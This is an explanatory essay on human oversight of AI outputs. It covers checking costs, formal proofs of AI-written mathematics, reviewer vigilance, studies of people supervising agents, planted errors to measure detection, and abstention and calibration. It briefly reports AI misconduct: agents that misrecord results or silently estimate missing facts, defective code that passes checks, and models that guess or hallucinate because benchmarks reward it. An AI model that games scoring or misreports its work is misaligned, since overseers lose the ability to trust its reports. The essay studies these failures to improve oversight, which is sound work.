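Even an incomplete automatic check can save a lot of time. Suppose a test that takes none of the reviewer's time catches 70% of the errors in the earlier example, reducing the error rate from 5% to 1.5%. To reach 1%, she then has to check only 37% of the outputs that pass. Her average time per task falls from 34 minutes to about 18, although she still can't tell in advance which outputs contain the remaining errors.

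### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take an expert days or weeks. A computer can do the logical part of the check if someone first writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean. This translation, called formalisation, used to take people a lot of work, but AI systems can now do some of it. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it.

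On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts covered 372 families of related results, selected from attempts at about 4,000 problems. Each result took an average of about three hours of computation by the standard of ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. About 42% of the main results came with a formal proof in Lean, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*.

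If each family has one main result, about 216 of those results had no formal proof. If each took 40 hours to check, an expert working full-time would need about five years. The actual time per proof is unknown and surely varies, but human checking would be slow even if each took far less. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, called just going through the full list of abstracts overwhelming.

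A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair proofs. Nobody had checked the whole collection by then, so these numbers are not an error rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results without a Lean proof.

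Formal proofs help locate errors as well as detect them. A mathematician may not be able to predict which proofs the model will get wrong, but she can see which ones a computer has checked and spend her time on the rest. She can also start with manuscripts that others depend on, because an error in one of them may affect several others.

However, someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof for Navier–Stokes did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. A reader who assumed the formal check showed the paper was right would still have been wrong about what the computer had verified.

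Checking a statement usually takes much less time than checking its proof. The public leaderboard run by Lean divides the work this way, with a program verifying submitted solutions and new problems going through a careful review. This approach would not settle whether a result is new or important, which mathematicians still have to judge.

### When checking means repeating the work

Other kinds of work have no equivalent of a formal proof. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, interviewed 17 people with experience of US public defence, which provides lawyers for defendants who cannot afford their own. They saw the most promise in using AI to transcribe and summarise large volumes of digital evidence, and wanted people to strictly verify AI's legal research.

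A lawyer can check some parts of an AI system's legal research quickly. For example, she can look up a cited court case to see whether it exists. Many people evidently skip even this check, since by April 2026 one tracker had recorded 1,345 incidents in which courts identified fabricated citations. Checking whether a real case supports her argument takes longer, because she has to read it.

Video evidence can take far longer to check. Suppose a lawyer uses an AI system to summarise 40 hours of police body-camera footage. She needs only a minute to confirm that an officer gave a warning at a time listed in the summary. But she would have to watch all 40 hours to confirm that no officer gave one, and that is the work she hoped to avoid. Watching a random tenth of the footage would give her only about a 10% chance of seeing a single brief warning that the system missed.

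In the earlier calculation, if a check takes as long as the task, it uses more time than the AI saves. The lawyer can still use the system to find useful moments and check each one, because a false report wastes only a minute of her time. But if her case depends on there being no warning, she has to watch the footage herself or accept the risk that the system missed one.

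## Human reviewers when errors are rare and unmarked

The calculations so far used a fixed detection rate for the reviewer, usually 90%. A real reviewer's detection rate depends on how common errors are, how convincing the outputs look and what the reviewer gains by looking closely. A better AI system can lower that rate by making errors rarer, outputs more convincing and close checking less rewarding. Many organisations nevertheless depend on human reviewers. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which rely mainly on human evaluation.

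### What makes oversight effective

Human oversight is *effective* if the person doing it has the information, time, competence and authority to notice a wrong output and correct it. A manager who approves 200 AI-drafted refunds an hour is present but lacks time. A lawyer who sees only a summary of a video lacks information, and a nurse who cannot change an AI-generated schedule lacks authority. What counts is the share of errors that the person corrects:

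share corrected = *q* × *d* × *r*,

where *q* is the share of outputs she examines, *d* is her detection rate, and *r* is the chance that she puts right an error she has noticed. The earlier formula for the residual error rate set *r* to 1. If she examines 90% of outputs, notices 60% of the errors in them and puts right 80% of those, she corrects only 43% of all errors, even though she looked at nine outputs in ten.

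A reviewer can also introduce errors by changing right answers. Suppose a system gets 5% of its outputs wrong, and a reviewer corrects half of those but spoils 3% of the right ones. The final error rate is 2.5% + 2.85%, or about 5.4%, which is worse than no review. When errors are rarer, she has to leave more right answers alone for each error she corrects.

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI shows that human involvement does not guarantee a better result. Margondai and colleagues summarise the evidence as showing that humans and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Most of the experiments used older systems, so the size of the average effect is a poor guide to the size of the effect with current ones.

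### Rare errors

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *prevalence effect*. They measure it in *visual search* experiments, in which people look through many images for a target, such as a weapon in an X-rayed bag. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, Wolfe and colleagues found that searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that trained radiologists and airport security officers show the effect too. In North America, about three or four in every 1,000 women screened for breast cancer have the disease, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, so radiologists search for targets even rarer than those in Wolfe's experiment.

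Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe three possible causes of the effect. When targets are rare, people may give up the search sooner, demand stronger evidence before calling something a target, or pay less attention to features the target would have.

When an AI system makes fewer errors, fewer can get through in total even if the reviewer catches a smaller share of them. With Wolfe's figures, a reviewer of 10,000 outputs would miss 350 of 5,000 errors from a system that is wrong half the time, and 30 of 100 from one that is wrong 1% of the time. She would have missed only 7 of the 100 if her detection rate had stayed the same. Improving the AI lets more errors through only if the share she misses rises by a larger factor than the error rate falls. For example, if she notices 90% of errors when the system is wrong 5%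 of the time, a system that is wrong 1% of the time would leave more errors only if her detection rate fell below 50%.

These figures may not apply to AI outputs. Someone searching for a weapon takes seconds and knows roughly what to look for, while someone reviewing an AI-drafted contract reads for much longer and does not know what form an error will take.

### Convincing errors

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. The consultants who did worse on the brand task with GPT-4 than without it probably showed this bias, since they could have ignored its answer.

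Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how 36 people oversaw a coding agent that wrote Python programs. The agent's code was either correct, defective but able to pass the automatic checks, or defective in a way that made the checks fail. Participants readily recognised faulty code when the checks failed, but often missed defects when the checks passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, some never produced evidence that would have revealed the defect, and some saw such evidence and misread it.

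Automation bias may not explain all the missed defects. The agent wrote all the code, so the study cannot show whether participants would have caught more of the same defects in a colleague's work. It does show how much they depended on an outside signal that something was wrong.

Interviews with 12 other people suggest why attention lapses. One said they examined an AI system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing well. Another rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless it wasn't working. This is a sensible way to save time if errors cause visible problems, but it leaves other errors uncorrected.

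### Three studies of people checking an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent's display lists its plan, its actions and summaries of them, alongside screenshots of the pages it visited.

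In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Their results were wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In the pizza error, the agent's log recorded three items in the shopping cart when there were two, and the participant believed the log. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer, so *r* was zero even though they had the information to detect the error.

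The second study compared three summaries of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed what a correct answer required and what the agent had assumed. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the cited text and 65% with the specification. Each summary was used with different tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Of the three summaries, the flowchart shows the agent's plan best, but an agent can follow a sensible plan and still carry out a step badly.

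For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked both to the relevant text and screenshots. New participants had about five minutes to judge each answer. The answers were produced with OpenAI's GPT-5, and half were wrong.

| | Existing display | New display |
|---|---|---|
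| Wrong answers that participants recognised | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers that participants rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Correct judgements overall | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they recognised an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when they accepted a right answer (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Average confidence when they accepted a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

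The new display helped participants find errors faster, but they didn't find more of them. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two right answers that participants had rejected with the existing display. The percentages and averages reported in the paper together imply the counts.

The change in confidence may matter more than the time saved. With the existing display, participants were less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for the less confident approvals to be checked again. With the new display, they were about equally confident in both. One possible reason is that when the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the new display also marked it as met.

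These results are imprecise because the study had so few participants. The confidence interval for the time saved includes zero, and the one for the rise in confidence about missed errors only just excludes it. The display could also have raised or lowered the detection rate by 25 percentage points without the study reliably detecting it. Still, a detection rate of 54% is low, given that half the answers contained an error, the participants' only job was to judge them, and many used the browser they were given to redo the task. Everyday users will usually see fewer errors and make less effort.

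### What vigilance costs

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argue that keeping a reviewer vigilant becomes more expensive as AI gets more accurate. According to *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a partly AI-generated summary of their research from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, an organisation may rationally delay adopting a better system, accept its occasional failures without review, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* also presents a formal model in which better AI reduces human effort.

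Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, generalise the argument and set out its assumptions. The employer cannot observe the reviewer's effort. The reviewer weighs only her pay against the cost of that effort. Her pay depends only on whether the final outputs are right, and it can't be negative. If the AI errs with probability *p* and an effort of *e* gives her a detection rate of *d*(*e*), the final output is right with probability

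1 − *p*(1 − *d*(*e*)).

Her effort matters only when the AI is wrong, so its effect on her pay shrinks as *p* falls. Yin and colleagues prove that if a risk-neutral reviewer's pay rises in proportion to the number of correct outputs, the expected payment needed to sustain a given effort is at least a constant divided by *p*. Other accuracy-based pay rules may cost less, but the payment still grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

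Suppose checking an output takes effort that the reviewer values at $5, and she notices 90% of errors. If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct output by 4.5 percentage points, so she must be paid at least $111 per correct output for checking to be worth the effort. If the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, she must be paid at least $1,111. The employer has to pay this for almost every output, because almost all of them are correct even without checking.

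Much of this cost comes from the payment rule. If the employer instead paid a bounty only when she corrected a real AI error, the bounty would still have to be $111 or $1,111, but she would earn it on only 4.5% or 0.45% of outputs. The average cost would therefore be $5 per output in both cases. The employer would have to confirm each correction, and a reviewer who disliked risk would want more than $5 on average. A reward earned once in 222 outputs may also do little to hold her attention. Even so, the example shows that better AI does not have to make vigilance unaffordable. Reviewers may also care about doing their job well, though the Wharton summary argues that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails.

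The cost also depends on whether people can predict errors. Suppose the AI is wrong 0.5% of the time, but all its errors fall in one tenth of the tasks, and the reviewer can recognise which tasks those are. The AI is then wrong on 5% of those tasks, so she needs $111 per right output instead of $1,111, and only for those tasks. The Wharton summary similarly recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others.

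### Agents and the skills of their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents make human review harder. A user has to pursue her own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging its steps and anticipating their consequences. The agent produces material faster than she can read it and repeatedly asks for permission, until she stops paying close attention to what she approves. Mitchell and colleagues call this "approval fatigue".

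Mitchell and colleagues also argue that oversight weakens the overseer's critical thinking and professional skill. They extend an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when she has to step in.

The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is mixed. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced doctors who had begun using AI in colonoscopies. When they worked without it, they found adenomas, which are growths that can become cancerous, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection. Two meta-analyses of classroom studies found that calculators improved students' skills, which gives some reason for optimism.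 However, students using calculators still had to decide what to calculate, and an AI agent may make that decision for its user.

Mitchell and colleagues propose deliberate pauses at important moments, rotation of reviewers, training in recognising fatigue, and measures to preserve professional skill. An organisation can also ask people for fewer decisions. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (Zhu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) compared two ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 for social science research. When the model did everything, 72% of 100 runs had a critical failure, compared with 16% when people had to approve the research question, method and publication, and ordinary code handled the data and statistics.

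Another experiment suggests that the human decisions and the ordinary code each contributed to the improvement. But the researchers did not measure how closely people paid attention, and serious problems turned up in most runs, so reviewers had little chance to become complacent.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment. Mitchell and colleagues summarise the requirement as follows: overseers must be able to monitor the system for anomalies, remain alert to automation bias, interpret the system's outputs, and intervene or override those outputs. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such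 as medical devices.

Article 14 covers much of what effective oversight needs, especially information and authority. But it sets no minimum detection rate, and a person can know about automation bias and still accept a wrong answer. Naito points out that such rules presuppose reviewers with enough capacity to scrutinise what they approve, whatever the volume.

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that people often cannot do what oversight rules require. In his view, the rules then create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems. The reviewer may take the blame for an error she had no realistic chance of catching.

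This objection is strong against rules that require only a person's presence, but weaker against rules that require proof of performance. Green himself wants agencies to show evidence that their oversight works before they adopt a system. An organisation could provide this evidence by measuring what share of errors its reviewers catch.

### Measuring detection with planted errors

Many countries require airports to use *threat image projection*, in which software adds a fictitious weapon to the X-ray image of a real bag. Screeners who spot the weapon learn immediately that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must retrain, according to Becker and colleagues' paper on probe trials.

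An employer could likewise plant known errors among AI outputs, as long as someone removes any the reviewer misses. If she catches 40 of 50 planted errors, her estimated detection rate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 67% to 89%. If she also finds 18 real errors, the estimated total is 18/0.8, or 22.5, so she has probably missed 4 or 5.

Planted errors can also improve detection. In the first probe-trial experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among similar shapes in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback. For about half the students, all of the added displays contained a T, and for the others, half did. Both groups found more of the rare targets in the original displays, with no significant rise in false alarms. A later experiment suggests that planted targets help mainly because people come to expect more targets,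 not because of the feedback.

Other attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have had less success. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven methods Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets improved their detection, although prevalence had a stronger effect. Planted errors are not necessarily better than a second reviewer. According to the full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening.

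Planting errors could also solve the payment problem. Yin and colleagues propose a bonus for each planted error that a reviewer corrects. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, the reviewer in the earlier example needs a $111 bonus for each one she corrects, however rarely the AI itself is wrong, and the average cost stays at $5 per output. The researchers tested their scheme only on simulated reviewers, who responded to incentives exactly as the theory assumes.

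The same measurement works for AI reviewers. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked AI-written drafts by looking up individual lines in companies' financial statements. It caught about a third of the planted errors with one lookup and all of them with nine. It also checked more when the researchers told it errors were more common, so a low error rate can make an AI reviewer less thorough too.

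The main difficulty is making planted errors resemble real ones. In another of the probe-trial experiments, students searched for both a T and an O, and planted targets helped mainly with whichever letter the researchers planted more often. A reviewer who is used to planted calculation mistakes may therefore get no better at noticing a missing clause.

Unrealistic planted errors also distort the measurement. If the reviewer catches 80% of planted errors but only 40% of real ones, the 18 real errors she found imply a total of 45. She would then have missed 27, six times the estimate based on planted errors.

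Yin and colleagues suggest planting past AI mistakes that people caught and corrected. These are realistic, but they don't include the errors that every reviewer missed. To find those, an organisation has to give a random sample of approved outputs to someone with more time or expertise, or use tasks whose right answers it already knows.

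## Models that abstain or state their confidence

Planted errors can show how many mistakes a reviewer misses, but not where the next real one is. The system might indicate this by *abstaining*, which means declining to answer because it may be wrong, or by attaching a confidence figure to each answer. According to the sixth premise, neither signal is good enough to replace human foresight.

### Chow's rule and coverage

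Suppose a wrong answer costs 1 and abstaining costs *c*. A system that is right with probability *p* loses 1 − *p* on average if it answers and *c* if it abstains, so it should answer only when

*p* ≥ 1 − *c*.

This is *Chow's rule*, named after C. K. Chow, who studied when a machine that reads printed characters should reject a character instead of guessing. If an error on an invoice costs a company $100 and a clerk can process the invoice by hand for $10, then *c* is 0.1, and the system should process an invoice only if it has at least a 90% chance of getting it right.

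A system's *coverage* is the share of tasks it answers. Suppose a well-calibrated system receives 1,000 questions. It is 99% confident on 500 of them, 95% on 200, 80% on another 200 and 45% on the last 100.

| Answers only at or above | Coverage | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers | Right answers withheld | Total cost if *c* = 0.1 | Total cost if *c* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100% | 110 | 11% | 0 | 110 | 110 |
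| 80% | 90% | 55 | 6.1% | 45 | 65 | 85 |
| 95% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 205 | 45 | 105 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1% | 395 | 55 | 155 |

The policy with the lowest penalty follows Chow's rule in both columns. When the penalty for abstaining is 0.1, the rule sets the confidence threshold at 90%, so the system should answer only when it is 95% or 99% confident. When the penalty is 0.3, the threshold falls to 70%, so the system should also answer when it is 80% confident.

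On a graph of error rate against coverage, the error rate would rise from 1% at half coverage to 11% at full coverage. It rises because of discrimination, the system's tendency to be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. If the system were 89% confident in every answer, the curve would be flat at 11%.

Abstention also works as targeted review. The 300 questions that the system declines at the 95% threshold include 95 of the 110 it would have got wrong, about 2.9 times as many as 300 random checks would find. However, a person also has to handle the other 205, which the system would have answered correctly.

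### Why models guess

Most tests of language models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models produce falsehoods instead of expressing uncertainty. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used right-or-wrong grading and gave no credit for abstaining.

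Under such grading, the system in the example scores 89% if it answers everything and 68.5% if it declines to answer whenever its confidence is below 95%, even though declining reduces its errors from 110 to 15. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for real models. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong, while GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained. The same incentive may help explain why avoidant answers had almost disappeared by GPT-4.

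The proposed remedy is to penalise wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold *t*, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75% and 9 points at 90%. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 points for 75%, but its own formula gives 3.) This is Chow's rule with *c* = 1 − *t*. With a 9-point penalty, the system in the example would score −100 if it answered everything and 550 if it declined below 95%.

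Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea in human exams and AI research. Kalai and colleagues add that the test instructions should include the penalty, because it determines how confident a model should be before it answers. They also want to change the benchmarks that developers already compete on, because developers can easily ignore a separate test of hallucination.

Right-or-wrong grading certainly rewards guessing, but it is less certain how much of models' behaviour this explains. Developers choose their own training rewards, so they can penalise wrong answers even if public leaderboards do not. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post about the 2025 paper, describes evaluations as setting the wrong incentives rather than directly causing hallucinations.

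Some errors also originate earlier, in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. The 2025 paper shows that if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should be expected to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This assumes that the model's probabilities are well calibrated and that there are many possible wrong answers. The result gives users a rough guide to where errors fall, since a model is much more likely to get an obscure person's birthday wrong than a country's capital. But there are exceptions. Models have often invented references, for example, even though books and articles are usually mentioned in many places.

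### Four models on obscure facts

In their 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to make models abstain. Each model answered 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and if not, it abstained. The published scores imply the following approximate figures:

| Model | Coverage normally | Error rate among answers | Coverage with the check | Error rate among answers |
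|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. It removed only a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which already declined a third of the questions without it. The second run repeated most of the remaining errors. The check also removed right answers from all four models, ranging from 3% of the questions for Claude Opus 4.5 to 13% for Grok 4. Every model therefore scored worse with the check on ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

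The researchers then told the models how much credit they would get for abstaining. The models abstained more when the credit was higher, but not enough. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four would have scored better by declining every question. At the 75% threshold, answering improved a model's expected score only if it was more than 75% likely to be right, so more than a quarter of the answers each model gave must have been wrong.

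SimpleQA questions are obscure, so these error rates are a poor guide to everyday use, and developers have since released newer models. A company can also partly correct for the overconfidence. If it finds on a graded sample that answers at "90% confidence" are right only 70% of the time, it can set a stricter threshold. This works only if the model tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The company would also have to set the threshold itself because, according to the paper, users rarely include one in their requests.

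### Questions that have no answer

Abstaining is the only correct response to some questions. If someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, the answer depends on the dog's weight, which the question leaves out. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions from 20 datasets, including more than 35,000 that had no definite answer. Some of these lacked essential information, and others rested on a false premise or concerned things nobody knows. A model passed if it declined, expressed uncertainty or pointed out the problem.

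Abstention results ranged from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

To test the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often on average when they should have. They did worse even on mathematics and science, where reasoning training usually helps most. The researchers had made some of these questions by deleting all but the final sentence of an ordinary problem. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and solved the resulting problem.

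A likely cause is that reasoning training uses problems with a known right answer and rewards the model for reaching it. In a series of models saved at successive stages of training, abstention got worse at the stage that used such rewards. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), it became more accurate on answerable questions but no better at abstaining, and on one dataset its abstention got worse. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

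The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but leave this out of their answers. If that is right, the difficulty is getting information the models already have into the answer. An instruction describing when to abstain made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more, without many more needless refusals.

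These results are from mid-2025, and the two reasoning models were modified open models, not the leading commercial ones. The small model that graded the responses agreed with human labels only 88% of the time. The test is also limited as a measure of how models handle ordinary mistakes, because a model might learn to detect that a dog's weight is missing and still give no warning when it miscalculates the dose for a dog whose weight is given.

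Reasoning models can nevertheless be good at stating their confidence when asked. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and many of the agents whose calibration had improved were reasoning models. Claude models did especially well, although better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. This is compatible with the results on abstention, because a model that would report 40% confidence if asked may still give a definite answer if nobody asks.

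### Ratings of difficulty before answering

A user deciding what to delegate would like a warning before the system starts work. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) asked language models to rate the difficulty of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. In separate sessions, 38 models attempted the problems in their original form and with an irrelevant passage added.

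| Model's own rating of the original problem | Right answers, original | Right answers, irrelevant passage added |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% |
| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% |

The ratings identified the hardest problems but barely separated the rest. Their correlation with accuracy was −0.185, and the four groups imply an AUROC of about 0.60. A reviewer who checked only answers to problems in the hardest-rated group would still find about 1.5 times as many errors as she would by checking the same number at random. That is similar to the gain from using human difficulty in the Korean exam study.

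The irrelevant passage lowered accuracy most on the problems the models rated easiest, by 17.6 percentage points, compared with 6.1 points on those they rated hardest. Part of this difference arises because accuracy can't fall on problems that a model never solved in their original form, and these made up 42% of the hardest-rated problems and 14% of the easiest-rated. When Akimitsu excluded problems that a model had solved less than a fifth of the time, the pattern was weaker and no longer statistically significant.

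The models also rated problems with the irrelevant passage about 0.2 points easier than the originals, but a difference this small could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the same flaw in a question can both cause an error and make the model less likely to warn of it.

This is a single-author preprint, and its pooled figures mix models that may use the rating scale differently. If one model rated most problems around 7 and another rated most around 4, pooling them would obscure the relationship even if each ranked the problems well. Difficulty also differs from confidence, since a model can rightly call a problem hard and still expect to solve it. But the confidence Claude Sonnet 4.6 stated before answering mathematics questions was no better a guide than difficulty ratings.

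### Uncertainty in long answers

A model writes an answer one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. One measure of its uncertainty is how widely it spreads these probabilities. In another single-author preprint, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) claims that part of the risk of error cannot be detected with any such measure.

The argument compares the model with a stronger one. If the model gives a token the probability *p*ₘ and the stronger model gives it *p*ₒ, their disagreement is *δ* = log *p*ₘ − log *p*ₒ. Averaged over the tokens the model might write,

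mean of *δ*² = (mean of *δ*)² + variance of *δ*.

Chakrabarti calls the variance "risk" and argues that it cannot be determined from the model's own probabilities. That is true almost by definition, because the variance depends on the other model's probabilities. Only an experiment can show whether the model's own uncertainty tends to rise when the risk does.

In the experiments, a model's uncertainty rose when it began to write a false claim but halved within one token, while its disagreement with the stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. Chakrabarti also measured *semantic entropy*, which is high when repeated answers to a question differ in meaning. It was 28% to 34% lower on false claims that immediately followed another false claim than on the first in a run. These follow-on claims were nearly four times as common as first ones, so a warning based on semantic entropy would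 be weaker for the more common kind of error.

But these averages cover only false claims. If semantic entropy fell equally on true claims later in an answer, it would still distinguish them from false claims just as well. Showing that detection gets worse would require comparing true and false claims at the same point in the answer.

The title also overstates the results. On FActScore, a test of factual claims, the estimated share of false claims from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from about 14% at the start of an answer to 45% at the end. The smallest Qwen3 model was wrong about 97% of the time at the start, so it had almost no room to get worse. The larger model was more reliable throughout, although its errors were more concentrated towards the end.

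In an 8-billion-parameter model, a claim was 1.7 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. A reader who finds an invented detail in a long answer therefore has good reason to check the next few sentences, even if they sound confident. The study tested only open models of up to 32 billion parameters, so the ratio may differ in larger commercial models.

### What readers infer from the wording

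Even an accurate internal confidence signal is of little use if the model's text doesn't convey it. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the models' explanations. Readers tended to overestimate how often the answers were right, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' did. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

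Changing the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence narrowed both gaps. That internal confidence therefore contained some of the information readers lacked. Suppose a model is 60% confident about a filing deadline but writes "The deadline is 30 June" in a memo. A lawyer reading the memo has no reason to doubt that sentence more than any other. If the model wrote "I think the deadline is 30 June, but I'm not sure," she would probably look it up. Such hedging helps her only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

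## Separate predictors of error and learned deferral

A model's hedges and confidence figures come from the same system that makes the errors. A developer or user can also train a separate program to predict where the system will fail:

- An *assessor* learns from a system's past successes and failures which tasks it is likely to get wrong. It needs only information about each task and a record of the results.
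- An *activation probe* reads the numbers a model computes internally while processing a request, called activations, and estimates from them whether the answer will be right.
- A *learned deferral rule* decides whether the system or a person should do a task. *Deferral* means passing the task to the person, and the rule learns from data on how well both perform.

Each can work before the system answers, so it could help people decide what to delegate as well as what to check.

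### Tasks described by what they demand

A human difficulty rating places a task on a single scale. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) uses 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding what other people believe, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how large the task is. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess. The scales run from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people can do a task at each successive level.

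GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales. Its ratings of a sample closely matched the researchers' consensus ratings. The researchers took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so a person would need roughly 11 to 22 minutes to rate one question on all 18. Users could understand these features of a task but would rarely have time to assess them.

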